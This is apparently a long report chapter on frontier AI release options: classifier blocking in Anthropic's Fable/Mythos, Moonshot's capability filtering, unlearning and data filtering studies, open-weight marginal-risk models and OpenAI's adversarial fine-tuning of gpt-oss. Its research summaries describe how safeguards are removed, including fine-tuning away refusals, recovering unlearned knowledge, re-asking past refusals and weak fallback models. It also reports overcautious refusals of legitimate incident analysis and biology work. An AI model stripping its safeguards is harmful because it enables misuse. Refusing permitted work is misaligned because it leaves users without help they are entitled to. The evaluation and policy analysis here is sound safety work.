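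Developers could make much deeper research possible without handing over the weights by letting researchers visit their premises and study models remotely. Some projects would still be impossible. A scientist who wants to know how different training data would have changed a model has to train new models, which access to a finished one doesn't allow. Other researchers need a copy that no developer can alter or withdraw, which only open weights provide.

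## Can a model be released with its dangerous abilities reduced?

In the strategy table, a developer could limit a model's abilities by blocking their use or by reducing them in the weights. Each option includes more than one method, and the methods differ in how much they hinder honest users and how well they keep working once someone else has the weights.

| Method | How it works | When the developer has to choose it | What honest users lose | If users can alter the weights |
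|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a smaller or older model | The model has learned less in general | Before training it, unless a suitable model already exists | Some of every ability | The limit mostly holds, though users can train the model further |
| Block requests | Classifiers screen requests and answers, and the weights stay the same | At any time, even after release | Work that resembles misuse | Users run the model without the classifiers |
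| Remove knowledge after training | Extra training makes the model answer badly on chosen topics | Before release | Some neighbouring knowledge | A little fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back |
| Leave material out of training | Software filters the data before the model learns from it | Before training | Every honest use of that material | The limit can last well for facts, but less well for general skills |

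Blocking is the only method that lets a developer treat users differently with a single set of weights. A developer that filtered virology out of its training data would have to train the model further, or build another one, to provide that knowledge to a vaccine laboratory.

### One model under two names

The best-documented example of blocking is Anthropic's public Claude Fable, which has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June versions, Fable 5 screens for hacking in two steps. A probe reads the model's activations in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

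A user whose request is blocked usually still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. It did the same with suspected distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers to train a competitor. For vetted users of Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards only in their own field. The first partners, in Project Glasswing, could use the model's hacking abilities, and Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would keep the hacking safeguards in place.

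Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks for the public.

| Type of request | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5.1 in September |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions about biology and health | Mostly redirected | Mostly allowed, after a change in August |
| Professional biology, such as virology and drug design | Redirected | Redirected |
| Finding flaws in source code | Redirected | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | Redirected | Redirected |
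| Writing exploits and testing systems by attacking them | Redirected | Redirected |

Source code is the version of a program that people write, and a compiled program is the version that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions gives this as the reason for treating source code and compiled programs differently.

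The public version, Fable 5, keeps some hacking ability because it hands hacking tasks to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with all safeguards off, Opus 4.8 completed 40% of the measured steps towards a working exploit, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. Fable 5's remaining ability is therefore closer to 40% than to zero. Anthropic ran these tests under its own conditions, so the results aren't comparable with the ExploitBench scores given earlier.

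That estimate assumes the classifiers work. They flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, after an average of 27 turns. Attackers would try harder to avoid them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful tasks, and found none. But Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

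The fallback model, which answers when the main one doesn't, can also be a weak point. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own September tests ran on the fallback model. An analyst therefore has to measure the whole system that users reach, including the fallback.

### What blocking costs legitimate users

Anthropic reported in June that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it puts an upper limit on the share of sessions with false alarms but doesn't measure that share.

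An average interruption rate can also hide which users are interrupted most. Suppose biologists account for 2% of sessions, and the safeguards interrupt 90% of their sessions but only 3% of everyone else's. The average is 4.7%, although the biologists have lost most of what they wanted from the model. Something like this happened when Fable 5 launched, because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Even so, the company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

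Anthropic could instead have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, which it estimated would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. Blocking a whole subject at first, and then narrowing the block, gave programmers and analysts the model sooner but made it less useful to biologists. Someone comparing release options can list a broad initial block as a separate option, with a schedule for narrowing it.

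Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives the clearest measurement of how much safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. paddo notes that the lost points came from tasks unrelated to hacking. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, scored 52.3%. The safeguards therefore removed 5.1 points of Mythos 5.1's 8.6-point lead over Opus 5, or nearly 60% of the performance gain from choosing the stronger model for this kind of work.

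The loss in performance was smaller on other tests. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 with its fallback still ranked four points above Opus 4.8 on an independent index of general ability. In November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the public model scored 74.6% on a test of scientific computing tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Because this was a different test, the 0.7-point gap doesn't prove that the safeguards improved, but it does show that the loss depends heavily on the task.

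Anthropic expected the September hacking safeguards to cause 60% fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than the previous ones. Customers need to know how often the safeguards still interrupt legitimate work, which a percentage reduction like this doesn't show.

A restriction harms users more if they don't know about it. At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, and didn't tell users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or a safeguard had intervened. After complaints, Anthropic made the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Visible fallbacks at least let people use another tool or apply for vetted access.

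### A lesser model may still be dangerous

Releasing a smaller or cheaper model avoids the risk that users will bypass a classifier, but the model's abilities don't all shrink by the same amount. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and the cheaper Opus 5 on two sets of hacking tasks. One used about 830 starting points in open-source software, and the other required working exploits against an old version of the Firefox browser.

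| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the open-source software crash, or did worse damage | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Reached the most serious level of control | 4 targets | 13 targets | 17 targets |
| Wrote a working Firefox exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as well as the restricted models but was much worse at exploiting them. This suits defenders, who mainly need to find and repair flaws. It also makes Anthropic's September change easier to justify, because the company already let the public use Opus 5 to find flaws in source code, and blocking the same work on Fable would have added little protection.

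A smaller model's successors can become as dangerous within months as the model it was meant to replace. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 was cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. By November, Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, had overtaken Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September, on dangerous tasks. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a hacking test and 82.6% on a protein design test, compared with 61.7% and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic evidently took this progress into account, because Fable 5.2 still sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 instead of the newest Opus.

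Anthropic has also tried to weaken one ability and leave the rest alone. ITPro quoted the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's hacking abilities. Companies used Opus 4.7, the public model, to patch their own software during Project Glasswing, so it evidently kept much of its value for defence.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce hacking ability in the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it was preparing to publish. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model in the class of about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot couldn't rely on classifiers because the weights would be public.

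Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It wanted the model to keep its general programming skills, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Constantin (2026) reported the reduction in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, but the model still scored far above its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

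The same three numbers support very different headlines:

- The filtering lowered the hacking score by about a tenth.
- It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.
- It removed about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.
- The published model is about two and a half times as successful as the one it replaces.

All four are correct, but only the last compares what the public gets with what it had from Moonshot before. Whoever decides whether to release the model needs to know what attackers could do with a model that scores 81%. Attackers can try again after a failure. If failures were purely a matter of luck, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. The real figure is lower, because some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries. But a single-attempt score still understates what a patient attacker could do.

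Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of hacking ability. This standard is sensible because it is based on the ability that remains in the model. Checking whether Moonshot met it would require testing Kimi K3.1 Pro against the strongest models already available for download. A comparison with an unfiltered version of the same model can't show this. Like other marginal-risk tests, the standard also loosens whenever somebody publishes a stronger model.

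The filtering probably achieved so little because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills. A model that can read unfamiliar code, spot mistakes and run long series of experiments has most of what it needs to write an exploit, and removing those skills would have ruined the product.

### Does removing dangerous knowledge work better?

Some dangers depend more on specific facts. For these, a developer can use unlearning on a finished model or filter the training data.

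Unlearning is cheaper because it doesn't require training a new model, and it can look very effective. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues used it on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score on questions related to biological weapons fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Later that year, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked models treated with the same method. Fine-tuning the models on just ten unrelated examples brought back most of the hazardous abilities, because unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of deleting it. Other researchers have since made unlearning harder to reverse by training a fresh copy of a model on the treated model's outputs, but this takes much of the computing power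 needed for a new training run.

Filtering the training data avoids the problem because the model is never taught the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of whether this lasts. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. To filter the data, they used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might concern biological threats, then checked those documents with a classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

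The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

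But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request or found with a search tool. For a hosted model, the developer could also restrict what the search tool finds. Filtering therefore protects least against a user who already has the right documents and needs help understanding them. The filtered models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times as large, and a much stronger model might work out missing facts from the science left in its training data.

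Later results are mixed. The most encouraging come from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens from the training data damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents. Filtering also worked better on larger models, and the largest filtered models did about as well on medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is evidence against the worry that larger models fill in the missing knowledge, although even the largest models tested were far from the frontier.

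Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) found a smaller effect. Filtering reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Anthropic called this a 33% reduction, which means two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained.

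The strongest evidence against relying on filtering comes from Evo 2, a model of genomes rather than language. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans restored some of the missing ability. The virus behind COVID-19 was not among the 110, but the fine-tuned model was still slightly better than chance at identifying mutations that help that virus evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

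These experiments used different models and attacks, so they don't establish a single success rate for filtering. They do suggest measuring durability by the effort an attacker needs to overcome a safeguard. Anyone could collect ten examples, but having to collect 300 million tokens of specialised text would stop many amateurs, though perhaps not a government weapons programme.

### How to list the variants

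Adding an option called "the model, but safe" would settle the analysis before anyone had tested a safeguard. With the payoffs from the original worked example, this option would have the full benefit of general release, 100, and none of the harm, so it would beat every other option whatever the chance of disaster.

The table below lists the variants separately. It assumes that p is 3%, which makes general release worth −20 and selected-first access worth 60. The benefits and harms are invented, and for simplicity the benefits are the same whether or not users can alter the weights.

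| Variant | Benefit | Harm if hosted | Value if hosted | Harm if users can alter the weights | Value if users can alter the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60 | 18 | 42 | 21 | 39 |
| Blocked requests | 92 | 30 | 62 | 120 | −28 |
| Knowledge removed after training | 90 | 45 | 45 | 105 | −15 |
| Filtered training data | 85 | 36 | 49 | 54 | 31 |

Blocking is the best of these variants while the model runs only on the developer's own servers, but the worst once users can alter the weights. Anyone who stole the weights could alter them too, so an analyst comparing hosted variants has to consider how secure the weights are.

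Small errors in measuring the remaining ability can also change the decision. In the table, blocking beats selected-first access by only 2 points. If the classifiers let through a fifth more harm than expected, 36 instead of 30, blocking drops to 56 points and selected-first access is better.

The developer may be able to combine those two approaches, as Anthropic did with Fable, a blocked version for the public, and Mythos, a less restricted one for vetted users. In the strategy table, this is one option made of two combinations, and each combination needs its own estimate of ability, benefit and durability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. The benefit of the whole option depends partly on how many of them get access and how quickly.

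Each estimate also needs a date. A June description of Fable would be wrong by September, because by then the public version could search source code for flaws. A less capable model that looked safe may match the restricted one a few months later.

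## When do open weights belong among the options?

A developer can include open weights on its first list of options for almost any model, since some users and researchers need a copy that nobody else controls. The option is worth a full comparison only if publishing the weights would add enough to what people can already download to justify a step the developer can't undo.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five ways open models differ from hosted ones. More people can get them, and users can adapt them freely and run them on their own computers. The developer cannot take them back or see how people use them. Free adaptation has benefits, but it also lets users remove safeguards.

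### The case for publication

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good example of what hosted models can't do. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that the team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers and finished the analysis without sending the evidence to any outside model provider.

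Nobody has measured how often APIs refuse such work. An emergency account for approved responders might have prevented the refusals, but it would not have kept the evidence inside the company. The case doesn't show that developers should publish their newest models, however, because GLM 5.2 was good enough despite being several months behind the frontier. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model on one's own servers as a fallback.

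Hospitals and banks have similar reasons to keep data in-house. Users of an open model can also set their own rules for what it may say, whereas a hosted model follows one company's rules everywhere. Kapoor and colleagues add that when many products depend on a single model, they share its flaws, and that freely adapted models may fail in more varied ways.

With a permanent copy of the weights, researchers can repeat one another's experiments after the developer has retired the model. Some studies also need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate realistic online conversation, including abuse. But researchers who want to know where a model's biases came from, or whether it was trained on the test questions, also need the training data, which developers of open models often keep private.

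Similarly, open weights only partly increase competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in computing at early 2024 prices. A small company that downloads such a model avoids that cost and can compete with larger companies to sell products, but it still has to buy or rent chips from the same few suppliers.

Supporters of open weights also argue that software becomes safer when more people can work on securing it, because thousands of maintainers know their own code, languages and users better than any central team does. This is plausible, but extra users make software safer only if they write patches and other people install them.

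### The case against

A developer can't recall published weights, and it has no accounts to close or requests to monitor, so it couldn't catch state-linked hackers the way OpenAI did on its hosted models.

The safeguards that come with the weights give little protection against a determined user. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models for hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. At advertised prices, a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but at that price an attacker could afford many attempts.

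Licences don't fill the gap. A licence can oblige a large company to credit the developer, but a criminal can ignore it.

Evidence from October 2026 also complicates the argument about many hands. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Open models can therefore help both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one flaw to work, while defenders need millions of users to install an update.

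### How much does publication add?

A model's marginal risk, which is what it adds to what people could already do, depends on the baseline. This might be web search, older software, models that are already downloadable, or the same model behind an API. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
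3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. It applied them to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. It also assessed two examples itself. In early 2024 it judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. That judgment is out of date, since models have become far better at hacking. The paper found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because image models that run on a phone had made such pictures much easier to produce, people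 had already suffered harm, and nobody could withdraw the models. This second example shows that publishing even small models can do lasting harm.

Comparing open weights with an API also requires assessing the API's safeguards. If they are weak, the API may prevent less misuse than the developer assumes.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework isn't complete enough to base a release decision on, partly because it doesn't weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits. The original worked example shows why that matters. Selected-first access was worth 90 − 1,000p, where p was the chance of disaster under general hosted release. Suppose open weights are worth 120 − 6,000p. The benefits are larger because of privacy and local control, and the harm is larger because the developer can't intervene.

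| What downloadable models already provide | Open weights | Selected-first access | Open weights are the best option if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 − 6,000p | 90 − 1,000p | 0.6% |
| 80% of the harm | 120 − 1,200p | 90 − 200p | 3% |
| 80% of the harm and 80% of the benefits | 24 − 1,200p | 18 − 200p | 0.6% |

The availability of a substitute to attackers supports publication only if the substitute is more useful to them than to everybody else. In the second row, a substitute makes publication look acceptable at five times the danger. Honest users can download it too, and once the analyst also subtracts the benefits they already have, the limit returns to 0.6%.

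Small additions to risk can also build up. If ten models each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, every one of them passes a limit of 0.5 points, but together they add 4 points. An analyst should therefore report the total risk as well as the risk each model adds.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey's model puts a time on the comparison with substitutes. A laboratory already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and a planner who cares about the whole of society compares four policies:

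- **Controlled access:** the model stays hosted or limited to approved users.
- **Selected defenders first:** chosen defenders get the model, and after a window the laboratory publishes the weights with safeguards.
- **Open weights with safeguards:** everybody gets the weights at once, with refusals and similar protections built in.
- **Open weights with few restrictions:** everybody gets the weights at once, with minimal safeguards.

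Three groups use the model. If sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, don't have access, they might steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers lack those means and act mainly when access is easy. The defenders are a large, scattered group of maintainers and organisations.

λ (lambda) is the rate at which a group finds a substitute, as in Commey's formula for a head start. The rates below are Commey's illustrative ones. For opportunistic attackers, the table uses Commey's simplifying assumption that they hardly ever find a substitute.

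| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of still having no substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 12.6 months | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17.1 months | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | About 100% |

To compare the groups over the whole future, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the capability, and counts later years for less. With a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year, permanent access from the first day is worth 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Under controlled access, a group gets

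λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

discounted years, which is 2.09 for the sophisticated attackers and 1.90 for the defenders. The expression always rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Here the advantage is 0.18 discounted years.

Publishing the weights removes the attackers' advantage by giving both groups the full 2.86 years, which is 0.95 years more for defenders and 0.77 more for attackers. Opportunistic attackers, who had almost no time before, gain the most. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm attackers do with the extra time and how much protection defenders produce. The laboratory also loses the ability to recall the model.

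The order of the two rates can also be reversed. With a rate of 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders after one year.

### The point at which release overtakes control

In a simplified version of the model, where harms and benefits add up, there can be a switching point. Suppose sophisticated attackers would do 100 units of harm in total if they had the AI model from the first day. Controlled access prevents the harm they would do before finding a substitute. If they never find one, it prevents all 100 units. If they find one at the illustrative rate of 0.95, it prevents only 27.

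Publication has other effects that don't depend on how fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes. It helps defenders and brings benefits such as privacy, but it also enables opportunistic misuse and makes some losses permanent. If these effects add up to a net gain of 25 units, publication becomes the better option once control prevents less than 25 units of harm.

Commey's formula for the switching rate is ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ (theta) is the lead that control would have if attackers could find no substitutes, as a share of the harm they could do. In the example, the lead is 100 − 25 = 75, so θ is 0.75 and the switching rate is 1.05 a year. The table converts the rates into average waits.

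| Net gain from the other effects of publication | Publication is better if sophisticated attackers' average wait is |
|---|---|
| −10 | Never better |
| 10 | Under 3.8 months |
| 25 | Under 11.4 months |
| 50 | Under 34 months |
| 110 | Always better |

Faster attackers make control less effective, which lowers the standard publication must meet to be the better option, but they don't make publication safer. The first row also matters for a model that would enable a great deal of opportunistic misuse. If the other effects of publication are harmful on balance, publication isn't justified, however fast substitution is.

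### What the four-policy comparison finds

In the full model, harm rises more than proportionally with the attackers' lead over defenders. Commey calculated welfare under each policy for one baseline set of inputs, then repeated the comparison for 2,048 settings that varied 13 inputs at once.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first | −1.067 | 31.3% |
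| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The welfare units have no outside meaning, so only the differences between policies matter. The best early-access window for selected defenders is 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year limit Commey imposed, so it shouldn't be read as a recommendation. The two leading policies are also more alike than their names suggest, because both end with the weights in public. In a programme like Glasswing, selected users get access first and the public later gets a hosted model. None of the four policies has that form, so the baseline is of little use for judging such a programme.

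Safeguards make a large difference even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' protective effect by 13%. A developer that has decided to publish the weights would therefore need a good reason to leave them out.

None of these inputs comes from measurements. The 43.6% is the share of the settings Commey chose to examine in which safeguarded weights came first, not the probability that publishing is right. When Commey narrowed the input ranges, the share for controlled access fell to 7.7%, and when Commey widened them, it rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4%. Someone who wanted a particular option to win could raise its share by choosing the ranges.

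The results are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the settings with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. How quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes had a smaller effect, changing that share from 25.3% to 12.9%. A developer with time for only one investigation should probably estimate how many new attackers publishing the weights would create, rather than how quickly a foreign government could find a substitute.

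The assumed benefits of openness matter just as much. In the baseline, Commey gives safeguarded open weights a yearly benefit of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for controlled access. Over the whole future, this difference adds 0.74 units to the value of safeguarded weights, but their overall lead over controlled access is only 0.35. Cutting the assumed extra benefit by about half would make the two policies equal, so someone who expects even less from openness could accept the rest of the model and still prefer controlled access.

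### Testing the version an attacker would make

A developer about to publish weights has to test both the model itself and what other people could turn it into. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that the larger version, which has about 117 billion parameters, did not reach the company's "High" threshold for dangerous abilities as it stood, and that attackers could not get it there by fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that publishing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in dangerous areas of biology.

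To answer the question about fine-tuning, OpenAI fine-tuned its own model as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without reducing its abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

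The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's main biology tests, and o3 was itself below "High". The hacking version barely improved. The original had never refused those tests, and browsing rarely helped. Neither version nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

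In the study, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models it was compared with, which exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But real attackers might get more from the model than OpenAI did, because OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools and didn't put back the biological material it had filtered out of the original training data. The first error affects only the comparison with rivals, while the second could also hide that the model had reached "High", which is more serious when a release can't be reversed.

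Outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio, examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked urgent. Its own Safety Advisory Group then judged the results, so the company still decided whether it had passed.

The baseline changed during testing. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available. After two Chinese laboratories released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. The conclusion was reasonable, but it depended partly on timing. Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels of capability without any single large step.

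Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague. Zhang wants them to write down six things before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
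- money
- the time available

OpenAI's description of its imagined attacker is fairly specific about skill, data and money, but less specific about the group's size and how long it can keep trying. Persistence can matter a great deal. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live network, but a patient group could make them in private while searching open-source code for flaws.

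Analysts can also underestimate amateurs if they assess each type of attacker separately. Once a skilled group has removed a model's safeguards, it can publish the altered copy, as people have done with many open models. An amateur then only has to find and download it. For open weights, tests of what amateurs can do should therefore use the most dangerous version that an expert is likely to share.

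Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". This limitation is a stronger objection to open weights than to hosted access, because the developer of a hosted model can still act on what it learns after release.

### Hosting first and publishing later

A developer can keep some of that ability for a while by hosting a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced them. In October, Moonshot again announced a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights.

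The eleven days of hosted access before Kimi K3's weights came out were long enough to notice an obvious fault, but too short for most defenders to repair anything. Defenders had no head start, because everyone had the same access. Moonshot had fixed the release date in advance, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page showed a countdown to it. AISI planned to run its hacking tests only after the weights were out, when the results could still warn defenders but could no longer change the decision to release.

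Hosting the model before publishing its weights would be more useful if the developer used that period to test the weights. Watching customers shows how people use the model with its safeguards on, but reveals little about what a fine-tuned copy could do. The developer therefore also has to give outside testers a version they can alter, and would then decide whether to publish the weights based on their results.

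As with Llama 3.1, many people who can download Kimi K3 can't run it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of its files as 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run them. A well-funded attacker could therefore have the model working before a small hospital does. Cloud companies can reduce this inequality by hosting the model for others, though they may then serve attackers as well. With Commey's baseline inputs, publishing immediately with safeguards is better than giving selected defenders the model first only if defenders start using the published model sooner than sophisticated attackers do. With other inputs, immediate publication can be better even without that advantage.

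### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models indicates how long a developer can expect its model to stay ahead of any model people can download. Estimates of this gap depend on what researchers measure.

| Published | What was measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
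| July 2026, AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so its figures showed open models catching up. Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's range, but the two use different tests, so it doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. The measured gap can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

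These gaps also expose a weakness in Commey's comparison, which assumes that controlled access permanently holds opportunistic misuse at 4% of its level under minimally restricted publication. If somebody else publishes a comparable model after six or seven months, opportunistic attackers can download that one. Withholding the weights then protects against them for only about half a year, which is valuable if defenders use the time but much less than Commey's comparison assumes. Publishing also brings less benefit, because honest users can download the other model too.

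Publishing a frontier model's weights would give attackers something they can't yet download, but publishing a model that is already seven months old may add little danger. A developer could therefore host its newest model and publish an older one once a comparable model is available for download. This would give researchers and organisations like Hugging Face another model to run themselves, and the developer could repeat the malicious fine-tuning tests, comparing its model with the best open model available at that time.

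The rule works only if another developer releases first, because if every developer followed it, no frontier model would ever become downloadable. At present some companies have a commercial reason to release first. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing Kimi K3 could spread it far beyond Moonshot's computers and help the company compete with American rivals that keep their weights private. A cautious developer that waits for such a company lets that company choose the date, and has to check that the released model is comparable to its own before treating the danger as already present.

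## How should the options be compared, and how can the list itself be tested?

So far the worked example has mostly compared two or three options at a time. A developer with a full list has to put every option on the same scale and needs a way to test whether the list is good.

### Six options side by side

The table below adds three options to general release, withholding and selected-first access. One is a limited public version, with its dangerous abilities blocked or reduced. Another combines that version with the full model for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. The last is open weights. Its expected harm is set at 16,000p instead of the 6,000p used earlier, which might fit a model that becomes far more dangerous once somebody removes its safeguards. As before, p is the chance of disaster under general release, and all the numbers are invented.

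| Option | Value | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 − 4,000p | 96 | 20 | −100 | −300 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
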